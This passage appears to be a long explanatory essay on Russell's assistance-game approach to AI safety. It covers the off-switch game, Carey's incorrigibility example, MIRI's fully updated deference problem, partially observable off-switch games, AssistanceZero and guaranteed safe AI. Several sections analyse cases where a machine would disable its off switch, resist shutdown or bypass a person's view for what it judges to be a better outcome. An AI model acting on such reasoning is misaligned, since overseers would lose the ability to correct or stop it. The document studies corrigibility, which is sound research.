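A person who judges correctly allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative, so deferring to that person yields U or 0, whichever is larger. Before the robot knows what the person will decide, acting is worth E[U], switching itself off is worth 0, and deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)].

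Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must be true on average, so

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

and the robot never loses by deferring. It strictly gains if it thinks that U could be either positive or negative.

For example, suppose that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.8) | If the action is bad (0.2) | Expected value |
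|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who judges correctly | +10 | 0 | 8 |

If the robot had to decide alone, it would act, but deferring is worth twice as much because the person prevents the bad outcome. A robot that is certain the action is worth +10 gets 10 whether it acts or defers, so it gains nothing by leaving its off switch enabled. The same is true of a machine built on the standard model, such as the coffee robot.

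The robot defers because it can learn about U from the person's decision. If lightning switched the robot off with probability q, regardless of whether the action was good, waiting would be worth only 4(1 − q), which is never better than acting. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and other colleagues had earlier tried to adjust a machine's utility function so that it would accept shutdown. At best they could make it indifferent to its off switch, whereas uncertainty about U gives it a reason to keep the switch working.

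The result resembles an older theorem about the value of information. In 1967 I. J. Good, the statistician who described the intelligence explosion, showed that free information never makes a decision worse on average (recounted in Neth 2025, *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*). Good's proof assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Neth doubts that real machines will meet either condition, partly because exact updating is computationally intractable.

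### People who make mistakes

Suppose now that the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. A good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e

This falls below 4, the value of acting at once, when e exceeds one third. If the robot is certain of +10, deferring is worth 10(1 − e), so even a very small chance of a mistake gives it a reason to disable the switch.

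Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The person allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β at 10, the person in the example wrongly stops the good action 27% of the time but allows the bad one only 12% of the time. Deferring is then worth about 5.4, still more than acting.

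Russell does not think a robot should always defer to people. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, for example, should not give the toddler an off switch. At his TED talk, the host, Chris Anderson, asked whether one could simply hard-wire a machine to comply whenever someone tries to switch it off. "Absolutely not," Russell replied, and gave much the same example. In his view, the machine has to judge how rational and sensible the person is. The off switch therefore works only as long as the machine judges the person using it to be sensible enough.

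Making a robot as uncertain as possible does not solve this, because a robot with no idea what people want defers readily but is of little use. The loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) generalised the game to other beliefs and other kinds of human irrationality. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) extended it to preferences that leave some options unranked.

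### A wrong prior or a wrong model of the person

The most serious objection is that the robot's beliefs may be wrong in a way that evidence cannot correct. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, a paper supported by MIRI, Carey (2017) shows how a single programming error can cause this. In Carey's game, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, either 2 or −50. With probability 0.9 the robot has the right formula. With probability 0.1 the formula has the wrong sign, and the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, either 2 or 54.

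The faulty robot prefers the risky action for either value of θ. If the person tells it to shut down, it treats the instruction as evidence about θ, but nothing it could learn about θ would make it stop. In 5% of games the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the person loses 50. That is an average loss of 2.5 per game, more than the 2 that the person can gain at best. The off-switch theorem remains true but does not apply, because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about U are correct.

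Carey then tries some repairs. Hard-wiring the robot to obey a shutdown instruction works unless the robot can avoid the place where it would receive one. Rewarding it generously for shutting down makes it do so even when nothing is wrong. Compensating it exactly for what it would lose by shutting down works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces its reward, but fails if doing so slightly increases it. Carey concludes that an off switch is needed most when other safeguards have failed, so it should not depend on the whole prior being right. He recommends a small shutdown module with code simple enough to verify, in a machine that has no incentive to remove it. He thinks this is feasible but does not design such a system.

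The robot's model of the person can cause the same problem. Neth adapts an example from *Human Compatible* in which a robot called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob estimates that the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and deferring to a perfectly accurate answer from Alice has an expected value of 40.5. Rob therefore does better to book without asking if there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer misrepresents what she wants, and people misspeak, lie and deceive themselves more often than that.

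A robot may also listen without obeying. Rob always has reason to hear Alice's answer if it can still book the hotel whatever she says. Deferring to her means giving up that option, a loss the theorem about free information does not cover. Neth accepts that ignoring Alice can be sensible if Rob's prior is reasonable. But the approach was meant to avoid specifying the right reward function in advance, and specifying the right prior may be just as hard. The stakes may also be much higher than a hotel bill. In his book, Russell imagines a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange, and a confident robot might carry it out without asking.

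Smitha Milli, Russell and two colleagues had proposed a partial answer in 2017. The robot obeys every order for a trial period while checking whether its model predicts those orders. If the model predicts badly, the robot keeps obeying after the trial. Carey replies that this check misses some errors. Suppose a robot cannot tell a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. It will predict its orders perfectly during the trial, but afterwards it may take the bad action every time.

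Russell's more general answer is to start with a prior broad enough not to rule out the truth. This would deal with Carey's sign error if the robot also considered that its formula might be wrong. But Carey points out that reasoning over every possible world and set of values is intractable, so engineers will have to use approximations, which can leave possibilities out. Even with the off-switch result, then, a robot still needs a shutdown mechanism that works when its beliefs are wrong.

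### Fully updated deference

MIRI objects that a machine that defers because it has something to learn will stop deferring once it has learned enough. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes a machine that thinks three utility functions are equally likely to be right. It begins to pursue the first, sees its programmers move towards the shutdown button and concludes that one of the other two must be right. If it can only guess between them, compromise or shut down, it may well choose to shut down, because people know which function is right and will pursue it afterwards.

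Suppose a compromise would score 50 under either remaining function, and people left to themselves would score 70. Shutting down is then better than compromising. But the machine could instead resist shutdown, find out which function is right and pursue it with its full abilities, for a score of 100. A machine that foresees this has a reason to resist while it is still uncertain.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had seen that their game was open to this objection. They wrote that the person's decision about the switch is the game's only source of information about U, and that if there were other sources, the robot might disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself.

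In October 2022, the blog Astral Codex Ten published *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky about the problem. The post gives a deliberately absurd example of a machine that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour, but does not know the colour. Once it asks and learns that the answer is red, it has no further reason to listen to them.

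Russell replied that "keep observing" is itself an action the machine can propose, and that it will let people object unless it is already certain what they will decide. He saw no problem with the machine continuing to observe if that is guaranteed to be harmless. But MIRI has in mind a machine that plans to observe and then do whatever looks best, and this machine may be almost certain that its plan is good. It is then like the robot that is certain of +10, which gains nothing by deferring and prefers to resist if people might make a mistake.

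Russell also replied that the paperclip machine is certain of something terrible only because someone gave it a prior that assigns zero probability to every alternative. He argued that even a prior that excludes people's exact preferences might include an approximation close enough to give them 99.9% of the benefit. Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops exploring when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He also expected that any learning rule anyone knows how to write down would end with an average far from human values.

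The post concludes that the dispute depends on whether the machine could end up with a model of human preferences that nothing can correct. That seems right. If the machine in Arbital's example learns what people want, resisting shutdown gives them 100 instead of 70, so they have little reason to object. The danger is that the machine learns the wrong thing, which is Carey's problem again. MIRI adds that the machine may start to resist before anyone can see that it will end up wrong.

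Russell's 99.9% is less reassuring than it sounds, because it measures the result, not how closely the machine's objective matches the true one. His 2014 argument about omitted variables implies that an objective that is almost right can still lead to disaster.

### When the person and the machine see different things

The original off-switch game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-authored, drops this assumption and shows that the robot can then have reason to bypass a perfectly rational person even though both want the same thing.

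In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the machine knows whether the available code is of the old or the new type. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these values:

| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
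| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always defers, the person learns nothing about the code. Running it has an average value of −1 on version 1.0, so the person refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so the person agrees. The expected value of this policy is 1. The pair does better if the machine runs old code without asking and defers only when the code is new. The person still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, so the average over the four cases is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

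The example seems artificial because the machine could just say which code it has. Garber and colleagues prove that if the machine can report everything it sees, it can always defer without lowering the expected value. In this example, full reporting raises the expected value to 2. The machine can also always defer without loss if the person already knows everything it knows. Between these extremes, however, giving the person more information can make the machine defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the machine always defers when the person knows only the first digit of the version number. When the person knows the full number, the expected value rises from 1 to 4/3, but the machine runs one type of code without asking. Letting the machine send more messages, though still too few to report everything, can also make it defer less.

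Some machines can also affect what people see. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies assistants that make a person's view less informative, and Garber and colleagues cite related work to show that helpful assistants can have an incentive to do this. In their own model, the incentive can arise when people do not consider why the machine has deferred to them, because extra information can then lead them to make worse decisions.

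A defender of Russell could reply that the machine in these examples bypasses the person for the person's benefit, which makes this the mildest of the three objections. Garber and colleagues answer that the payoff in the model may not capture everything people want, so a machine that avoids shutdown to raise it may do harm. They also leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice. Their machine makes only one decision and can consult the person without penalty, so the results provide little evidence about long-running systems that keep learning.

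Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give four conditions under which a machine in an assistance game will shut down whenever a vigilant person would ask it to. Two of them are that the person never asks unnecessarily and that the machine knows everything the person has observed. Few real situations would meet both.

### Whether permanent uncertainty is enough

Russell answers the worry that machines will stop deferring by saying that they will never be certain what people want. He has called the permanence of this uncertainty a key part of his idea. In his TED talk, he added that a machine would become more certain only as it became more correct.

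A machine that is unsure of its objective will keep deferring to people only if it expects that they can still tell it something useful. If it can learn nothing more, like the medical program that could not ask its patient, it acts as if its objective were fixed, even if its uncertainty is permanent. Russell concedes this, and the 2016 paper on assistance games proves a version of it.

How uncertain the robot must be before it defers depends on how reliable people are. In the earlier example, where the action is worth +10 or −20, if people make the wrong decision 5% of the time, the robot defers as long as it puts the chance of the bad outcome above about 2.6%. At 1% it is still uncertain, but it acts without asking. If the bad outcome is worth −20,000 instead, it defers until the chance falls below about 1 in 38,000. This favours Russell's proposal, because a machine that accounts for possible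 catastrophe will defer even when it is very confident. But it has to include the catastrophe among the outcomes it considers, and it has to expect people to recognise it.

Useful uncertainty could last a long time, because people's preferences change, they meet new situations, and they often do not know what they want until they have to choose. A machine designed to account for this would always have something to learn from them. This reply works against the simplest version of MIRI's objection, in which the machine eventually has nothing left to learn. It fails if the machine's prior or model of people is wrong, because the machine can then grow more confident without becoming more correct. Russell's claim that confidence and correctness go together assumes that the designers have got the prior and the model right.

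Some researchers have concluded that deference needs separate treatment. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) proposes research on machines that defer even when they believe they know better, just as a doctor may respect a patient's refusal of an anaesthetic despite being confident that the patient is wrong. It also warns that too much deference can be catastrophic, for instance if one person could order the system running a city's electricity to shut down. Because the right response to a shutdown request may depend on the circumstances, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the problem relative to particular circumstances. Someone then has to specify those circumstances in advance, the kind of task Russell wanted to spare designers.

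## What a proof of benefit would have to show

Russell chose the word "provably" to provoke. In 2015 he told Quanta Magazine that "provably" and "human values" seem incompatible, since values might always remain somewhat mysterious. He hoped that a machine could learn most of these values from human behaviour. It might miss some "bits and pieces left in the corners", but if it learned the basics, someone should be able to show that it could not be very harmful.

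That was too hopeful, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's later theorems on incomplete objectives show that what an objective leaves out may matter a great deal. A proof of benefit needs to give some reason why these omissions cannot hurt people badly.

### Games, programs and the world

Russell's early hopes came from work on computers that control physical equipment. To prove that an air traffic control program never lets two aircraft collide, an engineer sets generous limits on how the aircraft can accelerate, because their behavior can't be described exactly, and proves the theorem for every movement within those limits. The theorem holds in reality as long as real aircraft stay within them.

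Russell thought it would be relatively easy to prove that DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games, could never change its goal of raising the score, because all its actions took place inside the game. The proof would be harder for a machine with a robot arm, which might reach over and alter the device that displays the score.

What anyone can prove about software is also limited. Alan Turing showed that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, running forever if the prediction is that it will stop. The checker would be wrong about that program, so no such checker can exist. Many other questions about what programs do are "undecidable" in the same way.

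Undecidability doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. It's easy to prove that a program that only counts to ten will stop, and engineers can write important software in a way that makes proof easier. Russell was concerned about AI systems that rewrite themselves, because checking a program that could turn into any other program is as hard as checking all of them. Designers could require a machine to prove that a new version of itself is safe before adopting it, but the machine would then have to reject safe versions that it couldn't prove safe.

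"Provably beneficial" can therefore describe three quite different achievements:

- A theorem about a game shows that an ideal player in a mathematical model does well by people. The off-switch result is an example.
- A theorem about a program shows that some actual code has a stated property, such as never changing its own objective.
- A guarantee about the world would mean that real people are better off when somebody runs the code.

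Carey's robot with the wrong sign in its formula shows that a theorem about a game can be true without covering the program someone builds. In a 2020 conversation with Sean Carroll, Russell described the gap between a program and the world. Developers can already prove that a learning algorithm will, with high probability, perform almost as well as required. They might also prove that an AI system can never overwrite its own basic rules, but the system could still persuade a person to overwrite them. Russell compared this to spies who defeat a secure computer by bouncing a laser off the office window to pick up the sound of the keyboard. The proof of the computer's security is correct but doesn't cover this kind of attack.

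### Telling what people want from how they err

Russell's third principle makes human behaviour the ultimate source of what a machine learns about preferences. Ng and Russell had found that many rewards explain the same behaviour even if the person acts perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem is much worse if people make mistakes. They describe a person as a reward, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns the reward into actions and contains all the person's biases. A machine can observe only the actions. Here are two explanations of a woman who eats chocolate every day:

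- She likes chocolate and is good at getting what she likes.
- She hates chocolate and always does the opposite of what she would like.

A woman who eats chocolate may love it and choose sensibly, or hate it and choose perversely. Both explanations fit everything she does, and so does a third, that she wants nothing and eats out of habit. Any reward fits her behavior if it is paired with the right planner. Watching her in other situations would reduce the ambiguity that Ng and Russell found, but not this one, because a perfectly perverse chocolate-hater makes the same choices everywhere as a sensible chocolate-lover.

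Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation in such cases. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. A program that describes a person as sensibly pursuing their wishes needs little more than two minus signs to describe them as having the opposite wishes and acting against them, so the two explanations are about equally simple. The true one may even be among the more complicated, because it has to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. It remains a conjecture that the true explanation is complicated, but simplicity can't identify it when the opposite explanation is about as simple.

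Armstrong and Mindermann saw "no reason for despair". People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation. Designers could build these "normative assumptions" into a machine. Rohin Shah and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a machine could learn people's biases along with their preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues reply that the machine would still need to assume some limits on the kinds of errors people make.

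Russell told 80,000 Hours that a machine could form a general idea of human preferences from books and refine it for each individual. But writing a book is also behaviour, which the machine has to interpret. If it assumed that people always write the opposite of what they mean, it could get every preference backwards, however many books it read.

In practice, a machine can avoid the absurd explanations by assuming that people are roughly sensible and mostly mean what they say. The hard cases are more ordinary, such as the example in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) of someone who puts career before relationships. This behaviour looks the same whether the reason is ambition or social pressure. A machine may well guess the reason correctly, as friends often do, but a proof of benefit needs a premise about human error, which data on behaviour alone can't confirm.

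### Whose preferences count

A machine that is good for its owner may be bad for everyone else. In 2015 Russell suggested that machines could err on the side of doing nothing where people's values conflict, though he expected this to be difficult. Almost anything a powerful machine does will displease someone, and doing nothing favours those who like things as they are.

In *Human Compatible* he gives a broadly utilitarian answer, in which the machine gives everyone's preferences equal weight. He draws on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that each person has consistent preferences, that the machine's choices are consistent too, and that the machine never goes against something everyone agrees on. It must then act as if it were maximising a weighted sum of their utilities:

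W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and behaviour can't determine them either, because utility has no natural unit. Multiplying all of someone's utilities by ten leaves their choices unchanged, but it can change the outcome when their utilities are added to another person's. Say Ann values a park at 3 and Bob values a car park on the same site at 2. The park wins. If someone doubles Bob's numbers, the car park wins, although Bob's preferences are the same. Russell discusses this objection in the book and doesn't accept that comparisons between people are meaningless. He also sees a commercial difficulty, since a robot that cared equally about everyone might leave its owner without dinner to help people in greater need abroad.

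Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the "preferentist" approach altogether. They argue that adding up what people say or choose may not reflect their welfare or what is morally acceptable. The calculation is also intractable, and it gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, as Bob does when he exaggerates to get his car park. They would instead have each AI system follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate. Two of these critics have worked with Russell, Micah Carroll on recommender systems and Tan Zhi-Xuan on a 2024 proposal for guaranteed safety.

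Standards of this kind suit a program that prepares tax returns better than a machine able to reshape an economy, because nobody has experience of what such a machine's role should be. They also bring back some of the work that Russell wanted to spare designers, because people have to write the standards and may leave something out. But many roles already have professional rules and laws to start from, while nobody has comparable rules for setting the weights in Harsanyi's sum.

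### Preferences that change

Russell's theory describes an idealised person whose preferences are stable and consistent. He told Carroll that the gap between this person and real people was probably the hardest conceptual part of his program. People often don't know their own preferences. Russell had never tried durian, a fruit that some people love and others can't bear to smell, so he didn't know whether he would like it. A sixteen-year-old choosing between coal mining and librarianship has the same problem with much more at stake. A machine that is uncertain about people's preferences can cope with this because it can help them find out what they prefer.

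Preferences that the machine itself can change are harder to deal with. Suppose someone wants to learn the piano. The machine can provide a year of lessons, worth 6 by the person's present preferences. Or it can persuade the person to prefer television and then supply plenty of it, which is worth 9 by the new preferences but only 1 by the present ones. A machine that goes by the preferences people end up with will choose persuasion. One that goes by present preferences will provide the lessons, but it won't offer them to a teenager who has no interest in music and would come to love it. Parents and teachers change what children want, and most people are glad of it afterwards. The theorem has to specify which changes are legitimate, and Russell has no settled answer.

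Current chatbots have this problem too. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that developers train them on a snapshot of people's judgements, which doesn't update as users and the world change.

### AssistanceZero

Even if all these assumptions hold, someone still has to build the machine, and solving an assistance game exactly takes far too much computation. Until recently, researchers had mostly tried games with about ten possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones on a small grid. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein, Russell and colleagues built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

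In their game, a person and an assistant build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, where players place and break blocks. Only the person can see the blueprint. The building site is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten types of block, including air. Both players gain a point for every action that brings the building closer to the blueprint and lose one for every action that takes it further away.

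The team first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, with a simulated person. The assistant learned to do almost nothing. At first it did not know the goal, so most of the blocks it placed were wrong and lost points, and it learned to stop placing them before it learned to predict what the person was building. After some adjustments, including rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, it built 7% of the house. The team warns that rewarding it this way could be dangerous, since it may give the assistant a reason to stop the person from building.

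AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible moves. A neural network uses the game so far to predict the person's next action and the probability of each type of block at each position in the finished house. AssistanceZero then simulates how the game might go after each of its possible moves and chooses moves that score well on average. If there is a 70% chance that the blueprint has a stone block in a certain place, putting one there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. At 40% it would lose 0.2 points on average, so it is better for the assistant to wait and see what the person does. With the same simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158.

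The results depended heavily on how the person was simulated. Two of the team's models assumed that people act almost perfectly, and they finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people had finished 25%. Assistants that trained with these models did worst when paired with other models. The best results came from a model that combined planning with imitation of five real players. Like real people, it finished about a quarter of the house in three minutes. Many theoretical results on assistance games, including the off-switch theorem in its simplest form, assume the kind of near-perfect person that worked badly here.

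The team then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants that learned by imitation. One predicted a builder's next action and carried it out when confident, much as GitHub Copilot completes a programmer's code. The other had further training on recordings of an expert human assistant, similar to an early stage in training a chatbot. The table shows the results with the best simulated person.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Built by assistant |
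|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Prediction and expert examples | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Finally, 16 people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it once alone and once each with the assistant trained on expert examples, AssistanceZero and a human expert, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained on examples and 4.0 for the human expert, and they needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were particularly impressed that it learned from corrections. For example, if it built a wall too high and the person broke one extra block, it would remove the others.

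This is good evidence that assistance games can work outside toy problems, but the team tested the assistant and proved no theorem about it, so the result doesn't show that anyone can prove a machine beneficial. The task also has none of the difficulties described above, because one person has a single, unchanging goal that a blueprint records exactly. The team didn't compare AssistanceZero with the full method that developers use for chatbots. That method relies on people's ratings, and a single action such as a step to the left is hard to rate.

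### Successors in 2026

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed treating a conversation as an assistance game, in which one language model plays the user and another judges whether the assistant did what the user wanted. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues have since built a version that needs no special training, described in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026). They found that existing methods for solving assistance games, including AssistanceZero, can't handle goals expressed in ordinary language. Their assistant lists several things the user might mean, estimates how much better it could do if it knew the answer to a question, and asks only if the improvement outweighs the inconvenience to the user.

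In a test on household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a system specially trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. General reasoning models asked fewer questions when they were set to reason more, so more reasoning doesn't by itself produce the behaviour Russell wants.

The users in that test were language models too. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) shows that using a larger model to simulate users in training produced a better assistant if that model had learned from real people's messages, but not if it had only been told to play a user. As in Minecraft, the assistant depends on a realistic model of people. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) avoid inferring a reward and instead train a coding assistant to leave important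 decisions to the programmer. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, 2026) presents the first efficient learning methods for repeated assistance games with proven performance guarantees. In each round, the person has some preference and acts, and the assistant sees the action and responds. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held belief about the limits of computation is false.

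This theorem about a game is the closest anyone has come to showing that an assistant is "provably" beneficial in Russell's sense. It assumes that the person follows a learning algorithm, which few people do. The person's preferences may change from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant does, and the paper proves that learning has fundamental limits if the assistant can influence them. The guarantee also concerns an average over rounds in which the reward always lies between 0 and 1. The person can't lose more than 1 in any round, and a disaster in one round doesn't make the next one worse, so the model can't represent the irreversible harm that worries Russell most.

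Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a special class of games in which the robot can learn the goal from a single action. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes. For shape A the next block must go on the side, while for shape B it can go on the side or on top. If the robot uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning and starts out more than two-thirds sure of B, it will build B whatever the person does. For example, if it starts out 70% sure of B and the person places a block on the side, it still gives B a probability of 54%. The person can correct a robot that expects to be taught, because it reasons that someone who wanted B would have built upwards to make this clear, and concludes that the goal is A.

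### Guaranteed safe AI

Some of the same researchers have tried to get from theorems to the real world by another route. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, who include Russell, Bengio, Tegmark and Omohundro, propose combining three things:

- A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
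- A verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

They argue that testing alone can't provide enough assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, they write, and users got around its safety measures within a day.

Dalrymple and colleagues usually propose proving something weaker than benefit. They rank possible specifications by how much safety they would give, and the highest level "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts". A full proof of benefit would need a specification something like that. Most of their examples are much narrower, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. They also suggest the assistance game as one source of specifications, where the proof would show that the machine benefits the person in the game. But they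 add that many of the problems of learning rewards from behaviour apply there too.

The most obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a new molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells. People are harder still to model, and the authors doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. Attackers have already broken into formally verified computer systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs left out.

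Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a policy that the verifier has proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound is useful over many steps only if the model is very accurate. With an ε of one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability of safety over 1,000 steps is only 37%. Raising it to 99.9% requires an ε of one in a million, and someone has to justify that figure with evidence about the world.

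They also argue that an accurate picture of the world must be possible, because an AI system would need one to carry out a complicated plan against humanity. That doesn't quite follow, because a burglar needs to know only one way into a building, while whoever guarantees that the building is secure has to know all of them. As Russell's engineer did with aircraft, they allow for a range of possible human behaviour instead of predicting it, which partly answers this objection. But the wider the range, the fewer useful actions a machine can prove safe.

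Their last reply, the best of the three, is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This supports the method more than the name, since readers may think "guaranteed" covers the assumptions too.

### What better theorem-provers change

In 2024 the verifier also looked like a serious obstacle, because proving even simple properties of software took a lot of specialised work. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped to train an AI system to do this by having it practise on mathematical literature translated into formal language, which they thought might become possible within a few years. By late 2026 AI systems had found computer-checked proofs that settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so finding proofs is much less of an obstacle than it was.

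People don't have to trust the system that finds such a proof, or even understand the proof, because a checking program of a few hundred lines can confirm every step. This helps with Russell's worry about machines that rewrite themselves, since a stronger prover will find proofs for more of the safe versions, so fewer of them will be rejected. Turing's limit still applies, and it remains difficult to prove anything about a large neural network. To get around this, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying what the network produces or replacing parts of it with ordinary code.

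The checker confirms only that a conclusion follows from its premises, which is usually enough in pure mathematics. The premises of a proof of benefit include a model of human error, weights for different people's wishes, a rule about which changes of preference are legitimate, and a description of the physical world. A faster prover can show what follows from each choice of premises, and may show that some choices are inconsistent, but it can't show that the premises are true or fair.

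The gain is therefore largest for tasks that take place almost entirely inside a computer. One of the paper's examples is translating a program from the language C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to do the same as the old one and to be free of certain security flaws, and the world model is little more than a list of allowed inputs and things an attacker can do. Another example is a household robot whose specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", which a prover could not start on until someone had defined harm.

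## From the 2015 open letter to the Center for Human-Compatible AI

In February 2014, Russell told GiveWell that AI risk needed a technical framework, and that a dozen researchers might find one on a retreat. In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute held a similar but larger meeting in Puerto Rico, which lasted only a few days and had Russell as one of its chairs. The meeting did not produce a framework, but it led to an open letter, a research agenda and, soon afterwards, a good deal of money. Russell's research center, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, followed nineteen months after the meeting.

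### The letter and the research agenda

Russell drafted the letter and signed it first. In a few paragraphs, the signatories ask for more research on keeping AI systems robust and beneficial as they become more capable. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), a longer document that people at the meeting helped to draft, gives the details.

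A researcher who found Russell's fears exaggerated could still agree with most of the research agenda. Russell and his co-authors begin with the successes of AI and what further success might bring, perhaps even an end to disease and poverty. They present the new research as a continuation of the AAAI panel of 2008–09 and as an expansion of the field of AI. The short-term topics come first, and many were already respectable, such as which jobs machines will take over and when, who is liable for accidents with self-driving cars, and how to protect privacy. Russell wanted a ban on autonomous weapons, but the agenda only asks whether a ban would be enforceable and how it would define autonomy.

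In the long-term part, Russell and his co-authors argue that if there is a non-negligible chance that AI will surpass people at most cognitive tasks in the foreseeable future, some extra research is worth doing now. They repeat the story about Rutherford and add that the Astronomer Royal called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956. They argue that the chance doesn't need to be high, just as a small risk of fire justifies home insurance. The comparison is a little generous, because insurance pays out whenever the house burns down, while research on a danger helps only if it succeeds in time. A sceptic could accept the probability and still doubt that anyone in 2015 knew enough to do useful work.

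Russell was blunter when he spoke only for himself. The agenda's term for the danger was "potential pitfalls", but in his slides for a talk, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, he wrote that the AI community "may be running blindfolded" towards the biggest event in human history, and that the field might need to change how it defines itself. The slides are undated, but they quote a 2014 article and propose an idea he published in 2016, so they come from about the same time as the letter.

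Nearly 7,000 people had signed the letter by the time the agenda appeared in *AI Magazine* at the end of 2015. Yann LeCun was one of them, although he later told Russell that the coffee robot belonged to a fantasy world. His signature was consistent with that view, because people could sign the letter without believing that machines might escape human control. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of how many researchers shared Russell's main worry.

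The agenda also has technical content. It divides the problem of making AI systems behave as intended into four parts:

- Verification means proving that a system has the properties its designers specified.
- Validity means making sure that a system with those properties does not also do things nobody wants.
- Security means preventing outsiders from manipulating it.
- Control means that people can still correct it once it is running.

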